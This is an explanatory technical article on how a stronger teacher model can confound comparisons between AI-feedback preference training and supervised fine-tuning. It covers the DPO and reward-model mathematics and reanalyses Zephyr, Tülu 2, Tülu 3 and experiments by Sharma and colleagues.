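# Stronger-Teacher Confounds in Comparisons of AI and Human Feedback

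## How a stronger model can enter a feedback comparison

A stronger-teacher confound occurs when two training methods rely on models of different strength and researchers mistake the effect of that difference for a difference between the methods. A language model trained on another model's feedback often gets better at following instructions, and papers have tended to credit the feedback training. But if the model that gave the feedback was stronger than whatever wrote the earlier training examples, the gain may come from learning from a stronger model, and training on copies of that model's answers might have produced just as much of it.

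### The two stages of training

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a language model continues text rather than answering requests. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in two stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes a well-known early version in which people did all the work that later papers give to models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Contractors also ranked the models' outputs on a larger set of about 33,000 prompts and did most of the final scoring.

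The example answers feed the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trains the student, the model that developers want to improve, to reproduce given responses. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response to it, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that response. The training loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

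where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the set of prompts with their responses and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. The loss falls as the student gives more probability to exactly those responses. Nothing in the formula measures whether a response is any good, so the student's quality depends heavily on who wrote the data.

The second stage, preference training, uses preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, of which someone has marked one as chosen ($y_w$, for winner) and the other as rejected ($y_l$, for loser). In the classic version, developers first train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score $r_\phi(x,y)$, with $\phi$ for the reward model's own parameters. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

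$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that the labeller picks $y_w$ over $y_l$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma(d_\phi)\big], \qquad d_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l),$$

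where $d_\phi$ is the chosen response's lead in score and the average runs over $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$, the set of preference pairs.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the student so that its responses score well. The student writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

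Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student after SFT. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the student's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it has seen. Without a penalty, the student may also collapse to giving only a few high-scoring answers.

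This objective has an exact solution, and it shows what the second stage does:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best student is the reference model with its responses reweighted. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores 0.2 higher than another gains a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, in its odds against that other response. In practice the student also has to write a response before its score can count, so answers that the reference model almost never gives mostly stay out of reach. The SFT data therefore still matter after SFT is over.

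Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. The awkward constant $Z(x)$ cancels, because both responses in a pair share a prompt, and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model. They called the method direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

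The quantity $h_\theta(y)$ compares the student with the reference model on one response, and it is positive when the student gives that response the higher probability. A training step on one pair pushes the student in the direction

$$\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of steepest increase and the weight $w$, between 0 and 1, is larger for pairs that the student currently ranks the wrong way round. The first term in the brackets is the very step that SFT would take on the chosen response. DPO adds a push away from the rejected one. That overlap becomes important when a strong model wrote the chosen response.

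### Teacher, critic and judge

Training and evaluating the student involves three jobs. The teacher writes the responses that the student learns to reproduce. The critic marks which of two responses is better during training. The judge scores the finished student. Sharma, Keh and colleagues use the same division in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, but call the judge the "evaluator". A person or a model can do any of these jobs, and one model can do all three.

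Other papers use these terms differently. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "teacher" for the model that labels preference pairs, which is a critic in the sense above. A "strong teacher" may mean a strong writer of answers or a strong labeller, so the term is worth checking in every paper.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It used a model guided by a short list of written principles to evaluate harmlessness, and kept human labels for helpfulness.

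AI feedback spread partly because it is cheaper than human feedback. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between one dollar and more than ten, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. He reports that AI feedback became the default after some early debate, although leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Four points of entry

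The most visible way a strong model can enter a training pipeline is by writing the SFT responses, whose probability the student learns to raise token by token. This is called distillation. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines the term strictly as training a student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens, and loosely as training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. The two senses overlap in SFT, because replacing the teacher's distribution over complete responses with a single likely response reduces the strict loss to the SFT loss on that response.

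A stronger model can also enter less visibly, through the responses in the preference pairs. In the textbook case the student writes both responses, and the data are then on-policy. Many datasets are off-policy, meaning that the responses came from elsewhere. If a stronger model wrote the chosen response, the DPO step above pulls the student towards that model's text, whoever supplied the label. Sharma and colleagues paired one teacher response with one student response because that worked better than two student responses. RM-Distiller goes further by having a strong model edit the rejected response into a better one, which becomes the chosen response. When the model that produced a public preference dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues prepare the reference model by SFT on the chosen responses. Whoever wrote those responses then becomes a teacher as well, although people would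 describe the pipeline as preference training.

Preference labels can bring in a strong model even when the student wrote all the data. In its main runs, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used Google's PaLM 2 Large to label preferences for training a smaller student, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The student therefore learned from the larger model's judgements without seeing any of its text.

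A stronger model used for final scoring, unlike one used at other stages, can raise the student's score but cannot improve the student. Many of the results in this field come from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a strong model compares a student's answers to 805 fixed instructions with a baseline model's answers. The student's win rate is how often the judge prefers its answers. The first version used GPT-4 as judge and OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 as baseline, while version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo for both, so win rates from the two versions are not comparable. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version that uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

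The correction makes scores much less sensitive to answer length. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise answers and then for detailed ones, its score rose from 22.9% to 64.3% under the old method, but only from 41.9% to 51.6% with length control. The corrected ranking also agrees better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94). But the regression controls only for length. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that a judge may also favour students fine-tuned on outputs from the judge's own model, and a length term does not correct for that.

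### Why AI labels are also distillation

It may seem that labels are a different kind of thing from answers, and that a student which learns from labels isn't copying anybody. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels "can be viewed as a form of model distillation", and their procedure makes it easy to see why. They show the critic a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. Instead of taking only its choice, they read off the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", which gives a soft label such as 0.6 against 0.4. They do this twice with the order reversed and average the results, since models tend to favour one position. Then they fit the reward model to these probabilities. With $p$ for the critic's probability that $y_1$ is better and $\Delta = r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)$, the loss for one pair is

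$$-\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the reward model's two scores and $p$ is the critic's soft label. For a soft label of 0.6, that difference is about 0.41. The reward model is therefore trained to reproduce the critic's probabilities, which is distillation in the strict sense, except that the distribution covers two options instead of a whole vocabulary. DPO has no separate reward model, so the student fits the critic's labels directly.

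Bai and colleagues describe training on human feedback as distilling people's preferences into a preference model, and their own method as distilling a language model's interpretation of written principles. The term "distillation" therefore does little to distinguish AI feedback from human feedback. The important difference is how much information the feedback gives the student. A binary label carries at most one bit of information about the critic, while a written answer carries facts, wording and structure that the student may never have produced on its own. Labels probably convey less information, though a large dataset contains tens of thousands of them.

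Labelling has also become harder to distinguish from teaching. Zhou and colleagues call distilling preferences from language models into reward models "standard practice". Their method adds numerical scores from the strong model and a loss term that trains the reward model on the strong model's written answers.

### The confound, and three questions

A confound is a difference between two conditions, other than the one under study, that could produce the result by itself. Suppose two pipelines start from the same base model. The first trains it by SFT on a weak model's answers. The second does the same, then adds preference training with a strong model's labels. If a judge scores the second pipeline's model higher, that doesn't establish that AI feedback beats SFT, because the second pipeline also used a stronger teacher, which could explain the difference.

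The second pipeline may have won because preference training pushes down bad responses as well as pushing up good ones, which imitation does not do. If so, much of the gain should survive when the strong model writes the SFT answers too. But the pipeline may have won only because a strong model took part in it, in which case SFT on that model's answers to the same prompts would match it. Sharma and colleagues proposed this explanation for popular open models with GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic. The second student may also have won because it trained for longer, perhaps on more prompts. If the judge is the critic or a closely related model, some of the win may reflect shared preferences. Several of these explanations can be true together, and two win rates are not enough to tell them apart.

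Papers and their readers often merge three questions. The first is whether AI feedback beats SFT. A fair test uses the same strong model in both runs, to supply labels in one and answers in the other. The second is whether AI labels are as good as human labels. That test keeps the responses and the training procedure fixed and changes only the labeller, as Lee and colleagues did. The difference between the labels can be described with hardly any reference to the model's strength. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. The third question is how much more a model gains from a strong teacher than from a weak one. That test keeps the method fixed, usually plain SFT, and changes who writes the answers.

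Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Even if AI labels matched human labels exactly, training on either could still do worse than SFT on a strong model's answers. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating such a result as a reason to stop collecting human rankings, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, while a strong model doesn't have that difficulty with writing.

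## What published training recipes show

Developers of open models often publish a full training recipe, including the data for each stage and the model's score after that stage. These scores are observational evidence about feedback training, because the developers were trying to build a good model and changed whatever seemed likely to help from one stage to the next, including the strength of the models that supplied the data. Three recipes from 2023 and 2024 document their sources well enough to trace which models were used at each stage. Their models are long out of date, but much of the dispute over AI feedback began with recipes of this kind.

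### The construction of UltraFeedback

Both 2023 recipes, Zephyr and Tülu 2, use the same preference dataset. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from 63,967 prompts gathered from six public datasets. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. The pool ranged from small open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B up to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Bard and GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four responses in one prompt, along with written descriptions of what each score meant, and had to give a reason for each score.

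DPO needs pairs, so the Zephyr team averaged the four scores, took the best response as the chosen one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. This step both labels responses and selects which text the student is trained on. GPT-4 is one of 17 models, so it generated about 6% of the responses. Since four models answered each prompt, about 24% of prompts (4 in 17) had a GPT-4 response. Cui and colleagues report that the GPT models had the best average scores on all four aspects, so GPT-4's response probably won most of the time on those prompts. If it always won, GPT-4 generated 24% of the chosen responses, four times its share of the pool. GPT-4 therefore influences the student through both its scores and its responses. It also graded its own responses, which may have helped them win.

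The same arithmetic sets a ceiling on how strong the chosen text can be. The share of prompts with a response from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is

$$1 - \binom{15}{4}\Big/\binom{17}{4} \approx 43\%,$$

so at least 57% of the chosen responses came from other models, such as Llama 2 Chat or WizardLM. UltraFeedback's chosen responses are therefore probably a good deal weaker than GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts would have been.

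Researchers still train on this dataset. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports runs on 60,000 of its pairs.

### A GPT-3.5 teacher followed by a GPT-4 critic

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used Mistral 7B, an open base model with seven billion parameters. Training began with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and continued with DPO on UltraFeedback. The teacher was thus GPT-3.5 and the critic GPT-4, the sequence that is prone to a stronger-teacher confound.

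Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a more mixed case. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 at three sizes on about 326,000 examples. The largest source, with 114,000 examples, was ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. *Camels in a Changing Climate*, the paper describing this work, does not specify which version of ChatGPT produced them. Another 50,000 examples came from GPT-4, and people wrote some of the rest. GPT-4 was therefore a minor teacher before it became the critic. For the preference stage, the team copied Zephyr's approach and ran three epochs (full passes over the data) of DPO on UltraFeedback.

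| | Zephyr 7B | Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of the SFT responses | GPT-3.5 Turbo | ChatGPT (version not given), GPT-4, other models, people |
| Writers of the responses in the pairs | Pool of 17 models, including GPT-4 | Same pool |
| Critic | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, after SFT → after DPO | 85.7% → 90.6% | 7B: 73.9% → 85.1%; 13B: 78.9% → 89.5%; 70B: 86.6% → 95.1% |
| MT-Bench score, after SFT → after DPO | 6.64 → 7.34 | 7B: 6.30 → 6.27; 13B: 6.70 → 7.00; 70B: 7.49 → 7.89 |

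MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions on which GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval figures come from the first version of AlpacaEval, which also uses GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 was therefore the critic and also judged every row of scores.

In Tülu 2, DPO produced large gains on AlpacaEval but few clear gains on other tests. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, moved by half a point or less at every model size. The 70B model fell from 53.6 to 35.8 on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, and its average over seven tests also fell. Answers became 15% to 40% longer, and this version of AlpacaEval does not correct for length. DPO may mostly have changed how the models answer, in ways that GPT-4 rated highly both in training and in the final scoring.

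Ivison and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the SFT data, training the same Llama 2 models on their previous mix and on a new one that relies more on text from GPT models. At 13B, the new mix raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 11.2 points, and DPO then added 10.6. The two gains were 9.4 and 11.2 points at 7B, and 3.8 and 8.5 points at 70B. At the two smaller sizes, then, the new mix raised the win rate roughly as much as DPO did. The mixes also differ in size and subject matter, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teacher strength.

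Zephyr comes with a comparison that points the other way. Tunstall and colleagues trained four versions of Mistral 7B, with one epoch per stage:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

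SFT on the chosen responses made the model worse, while DPO on pairs containing those responses made it slightly better. This is evidence against the simplest stronger-teacher explanation, because if the student gained just by copying the better text in the pairs, SFT on that text should have worked too. But GPT-4 wrote at most about a quarter of the chosen responses, and a student that has already learned GPT-3.5's answers could easily get worse by copying a mixture of weaker models. The experiment doesn't show what SFT on GPT-4's answers would have done. DPO's gain on AlpacaEval was also only 0.4 points, with a reported uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each score. The larger gain in the final Zephyr model came after three epochs of DPO.

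Cui and colleagues ran a test in which the student could not learn from GPT-4's text. They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and three older preference datasets, which supplied more than half of the pairs, and used it to score answers from UltraLM-13B, another model trained on UltraChat. Sampling 16 answers from UltraLM and keeping the one with the highest reward raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 76.5% to 91.5%, with no further training of UltraLM. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses raised its average win rate over three chat tests from 52.9% to 69.7%. So a critic can produce large gains from text that the student wrote itself. The size of the improvement in answer quality is less certain, since GPT-4 was again the judge. On a set of knowledge, reading and common-sense tests, the average rose by only one point.

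### Tülu 3 and a stronger teacher

By 2024 the same institute had a much stronger teacher for the first stage. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3.1 and assembled an SFT mix of about 939,000 prompts. They generally kept existing responses written by people or frontier models, but had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, write new ones to replace those from weaker models. GPT-4o also wrote the solutions to their new maths problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

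The Tülu 3 team updated the UltraFeedback procedure for its preference data. Four models from a newer pool answered each prompt, GPT-4o scored the answers on the same four aspects, and the best answer became the chosen response. The final mix for the 8B model has 271,409 pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both far larger than the 8B student, among the models that wrote responses, and puts the cost of GPT-4o's labels at about $10,000. Only 19,444 pairs, or 7%, belong to the part of the mix that always includes a response from the student. In another 19,890 pairs, GPT-4o itself wrote the chosen response, and the rejected one answered a version of the prompt with a constraint relaxed. The Tülu 3 pairs therefore also contain a lot of text from models stronger than the 8B student.

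| Test | 8B, SFT → DPO | 70B, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 60.6 → 64.7 | 72.6 → 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 → 84.3 | 91.1 → 93.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 |

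GPT-4o was a main teacher in the first stage as well as the critic in the second, and DPO still raised the average score by about four points. This is evidence against the idea that the second stage helps only because its strong model is better than the first stage's teacher. Much of the gain is on maths problems with a known answer, where a judge's preferences don't affect the score.

The gain from the preference stage could have other explanations, though. The SFT mix still included a good deal of older material, including about 90,000 examples from FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks. Strong chat data was only part of the mix, and when Lambert and colleagues left out 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4, the 8B model's AlpacaEval score after SFT fell from 12.4 to 7.5. The preference stage then added more responses from strong models, partly to prompts the student had not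 seen. Longer SFT on such responses might have produced some of the same gain.

The team also ran smaller experiments that changed fewer things at once. One used the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses throughout and changed only the critic. Students trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3, and those trained on Llama 3.1 70B's labels averaged 56.6, the lowest average for any of the five critics. The choice among capable critics made little difference. The team did not test a weak critic, which might have done worse.

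Changing the responses seems to have mattered more. The final Tülu 3 mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and by 3.3 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the gap is wider at 70B because models weaker than the student wrote most of UltraFeedback's responses. The students also improved when they generated new responses and labels for the prompts in existing preference datasets. However, a student may not need strong writers in its preference pairs, since Geng and colleagues later replaced the 8B model's pairs with responses from models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters and matched Tülu 3's results.

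In the last stage of Tülu 3's training, the student gets a reward only when its answer passes an automatic check, such as matching the known solution of a maths problem. The 8B model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 in this stage, and its overall average by 0.4 points. No stronger model supplied answers or grades in this stage, so these gains, at least, cannot come from a stronger teacher.

### What a rise between stages measures

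A recipe with a weak SFT teacher and a strong critic reports two scores: $S_{\text{weak}}$ after SFT, and $S_{\text{pref}}$ after preference training. Let $S_{\text{strong}}$ be the score that the same student would have reached by SFT on the strong model's own answers, with the second stage's prompts and the same amount of training. Then

$$S_{\text{pref}} - S_{\text{weak}} = \big(S_{\text{pref}} - S_{\text{strong}}\big) + \big(S_{\text{strong}} - S_{\text{weak}}\big).$$

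The left side is the published gain. The first bracket is the advantage of preference training over imitation when both use the same strong model. The second is what the student would have gained from the better teacher, together with any benefit from extra prompts and longer training. A published gain of five points could come entirely from either bracket. The first bracket could also be minus three and the second eight, in which case the student would have scored higher if the developers had skipped preference training and trained it to imitate the strong model.

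Zephyr's one-epoch comparison allows a rough split of the 0.4-point AlpacaEval gain. If SFT on the chosen responses stands in for $S_{\text{strong}}$, preference training contributed +7.5 points and the new text contributed −7.1. But the stand-in is poor, because the chosen responses came mostly from models other than GPT-4. With GPT-4's own answers, the new text's contribution could well be positive, and the contribution from preference training would fall by as much as the text's rose.

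A rise in score from one stage to the next shows that the second stage as a whole, including its prompts, responses, labels and loss function, improved the model's performance on that test. That may be all a developer needs to know to decide whether to run the stage. Crediting the feedback method also requires $S_{\text{strong}}$. Comparing different recipes does not provide it, because the base models, the prompts and the version of AlpacaEval changed between 2023 and 2024. Measuring it takes a separate training run, which Sharma and colleagues carried out.

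## Experiments that swap the teacher

In early 2024, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute trained the students needed to measure $S_{\text{strong}}$, using models from 2023. They asked whether a developer with access to GPT-4 should use it to write answers for SFT or to compare answers for preference training. They had two reasons to doubt that comparing was the better use. Language models are often better at writing answers than at judging them, and a comparison can take more computation than an answer because the model first has to read two long responses.

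### The design

All the prompts came from ShareGPT, which also supplied much of Tülu 2's SFT data. Sharma and colleagues kept only single-turn conversations, which left about 46,000 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5. They then had GPT-4 and the first version of Claude answer the same prompts. This let them change the teacher while keeping the prompts fixed, which none of the published recipes did.

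The students started from several open base models, including Llama 7B, Mistral 7B and models from the Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the runs without feedback, the team trained the student by SFT on a teacher's answers to all 46,000 prompts. In the runs with feedback, they used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the other 90%, about 41,000, for DPO. For each DPO prompt, GPT-4 or Claude marked the better of two responses, one from the teacher and one sampled from the student.

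It would be cleaner to compare DPO on every prompt with SFT on every prompt, but DPO works badly on a model that has had no SFT. Zephyr, for example, scored 30.8% without it. To find out how much SFT was enough, the team trained Llama 7B on increasing shares of the prompts. Its score rose quickly at first, but increasing the share from 10% to 100% added very little. They therefore used 10% of the prompts for SFT and kept the rest for feedback.

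The students were scored on the first version of AlpacaEval, whose 805 instructions do not overlap with the training prompts. The same model acted as critic during training and as judge afterwards.

### The four combinations

| Combination | Writer of the SFT answers | Responses in the pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 SFT | GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 SFT + GPT-4 feedback | GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-3.5 and student | Usually more than 10 points above the baseline |
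| GPT-4 SFT | GPT-4, all prompts | None | Equal to or better than GPT-3.5 SFT + GPT-4 feedback, for every base model |
| GPT-4 SFT + GPT-4 feedback | GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4 and student | About equal to GPT-4 SFT, or worse |

Adding GPT-4's feedback to SFT on GPT-3.5's answers produced gains like those in the published recipes, except that Llama 7B gained much less than the other base models. The GPT-3.5 text in the pairs can't explain the gains, because the baseline student had already trained on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. The students did learn something from GPT-4's labels, at least when GPT-4 scored them.

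GPT-4 SFT without feedback did as well as or better than GPT-3.5 SFT followed by feedback. The two SFT setups differ only in which model wrote the answers, so comparing them isolates the teacher's effect far better than comparing the two SFT mixes in the Tülu 2 work. For these students, switching the teacher from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 helped at least as much as the whole feedback stage.

AI feedback added little or nothing for students already fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers, though it should have helped them too if feedback teaches something that imitation cannot. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback clearly beats SFT only when the teacher is weaker than the critic and the base model is strong enough to benefit.

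The team repeated the experiment with Claude in place of GPT-4 as teacher, critic and judge. Claude's feedback again added more than 10 points to GPT-3.5 SFT, and SFT on Claude's answers again matched or beat that combination. The result is therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to GPT-4. The team report results for combining Claude's answers with Claude's feedback only for Llama 7B. Feedback did not improve that student, and SFT on all of Claude's answers did better. But Llama 7B had also responded least to GPT-4's feedback, so it was less likely to show a gain than a stronger base model.

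The "about equal" result is also subject to noise. With 805 questions, the standard error of a win rate near 70% is about 1.6 points. For the difference between two students, it is roughly 2.3 points, or somewhat less because both answer the same questions. A tie is therefore consistent with a real gain of up to about four points, and Zephyr's published gain from DPO on this test was only 4.9. These standard errors also exclude variation between training runs, which the team could not measure because collecting the teachers' answers repeatedly cost too much.

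### The size of the difference for Mistral 7B

Sharma and colleagues report that DPO on GPT-4's feedback raised Mistral 7B's win rate by 14.43 points over its SFT checkpoint. In a separate test, they report a score of 71.1% after DPO. If both figures describe the same run, Mistral 7B scored about 56.7% after SFT on a tenth of GPT-3.5's answers.

They describe the advantage of GPT-4 SFT as "≈ 20 points", in a comparison with a reinforcement learning run that gained 3.36 points. The phrase has two possible meanings. GPT-4 SFT may have gained about 20 points over the 56.7% starting point, which puts it near 77%. Or it may have finished about 20 points above the reinforcement learning run, which puts it near 80%. Either way it beat DPO's 71.1%, by about 6 points or about 9. Entered into the earlier decomposition, the numbers are

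$$\underbrace{14.4}_{S_{\text{pref}}-S_{\text{weak}}} \approx \underbrace{-6}_{S_{\text{pref}}-S_{\text{strong}}} + \underbrace{20}_{S_{\text{strong}}-S_{\text{weak}}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 14.4 \approx -9 + 23.$$

This student scored 6 to 9 points lower after DPO with the strong model's feedback than after imitating that model. A developer who compared only the scores before and after DPO would credit feedback with a 14-point gain.

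A ceiling effect in the test probably doesn't explain why feedback added so little after GPT-4 SFT. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rise in win rate from 56.7% to 71.1% is an increase of about 0.63 in the student's score relative to the baseline model. Starting from 77% or 80%, the same increase would have added eight or nine points to the win rate, and noise would be unlikely to obscure a gain that large.

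All of these scores are low for Mistral 7B. Zephyr, built on the same base model, reached 85.7% after SFT alone. The two teams may have used different judging prompts and sampling settings, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Zephyr's SFT data had about 200,000 dialogues, compared with 46,000 single exchanges in this experiment. Sharma and colleagues write that SFT with GPT-4 as teacher outperforms existing AI feedback pipelines, but they are comparing it with their own version of such a pipeline, trained on ShareGPT prompts. On Mistral 7B, their GPT-4 SFT does not appear to have outperformed Zephyr. The experiment shows that a better teacher can replace feedback in a fairly small training run, but a student that has already learned most of what it can from SFT may respond differently.

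### Exchanging preference data between two students

Sharma and colleagues considered two explanations for Llama 7B's small gain from GPT-4's feedback. Llama's own responses may have produced uninformative preference pairs, or the base model may have had little capacity to improve through preference training. To distinguish between these explanations, they trained Llama on the pairs built from Mistral's responses, and Mistral on the pairs built from Llama's.

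| Student | Pairs with Llama 7B's responses | Pairs with Mistral 7B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the preference pairs changed each student's score by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, while changing the base model changed it by 23.5 points. Poor preference data therefore explains little of Llama's weak result. The team suggest that a base model's internal representations may limit how much it can gain from preference training, and that the other base models may have reached a similar limit after GPT-4 SFT, but they did not test this directly.

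The exchange left half of the text unchanged if the team kept the default settings. The code documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Language Models*, lists GPT-3.5 as the default writer of the second response in each pair. Much of the 23.5-point gap also existed before DPO began. Mistral's estimated score after SFT was 56.7%, already almost 12 points above Llama's final score with its own pairs.

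Still, the table shows why testing on a single base model is risky. On Llama 7B alone, GPT-4's feedback would have looked nearly useless even with a weak teacher, leaving hardly any gain for a stronger teacher to explain.

### A test with online reinforcement learning

The first version of the paper, which Sharma and colleagues posted in February 2024, contains only DPO experiments. The final version adds a test of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm in which the student generates new responses throughout training.

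The team started from Mistral 7B's checkpoint after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and trained a reward model on the GPT-4-labelled pairs that they had used for DPO. On 512 held-out pairs, the reward model agreed with GPT-4's choice 84% of the time. They then ran PPO with five combinations of learning rate and starting penalty for drifting from the reference model:

| Starting penalty | Learning rate | Change in win rate after PPO |
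|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | +2.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | +1.8 |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | +2.3 |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.9 |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +3.4 |

The best PPO run gained 3.36 points, against 14.43 for DPO. Sharma and colleagues suspect that their limited computing budget held PPO back. The table supports this, since the best result came at the highest learning rate they tried, and a higher one might have done better. To save memory, they also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters. The standard error on each change is over two points, so most of the changes are hard to distinguish from zero.

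The reward model may also have been a handicap. Each of its training pairs contained one GPT-3.5 response and one student response, so it could score well partly by recognising GPT-3.5's style. That would help little during PPO, when the reward model ranks responses that all come from the student.

The team take the PPO result as support for their main finding, since GPT-4 SFT did far better. But PPO recovered less than a quarter of DPO's gain from the same labels. The run is therefore weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning can use a strong critic, and the paper's case against AI feedback rests on the DPO runs.

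### How the design could affect the result

The most important design choice was that GPT-4 supplied labels but none of the text in the runs that combined GPT-3.5 SFT with GPT-4 feedback. About 41,000 binary labels carry at most 41,000 bits, or roughly 5 kilobytes, the size of a text of under a thousand words. GPT-4's answers to 46,000 prompts would come to 4.6 million words even at 100 words each. This difference favours SFT. It is a fair part of the question that Sharma and colleagues asked, because a developer has to choose what to request from a strong model. But the comparison can't establish that SFT would be the better training method if both methods received the same text.

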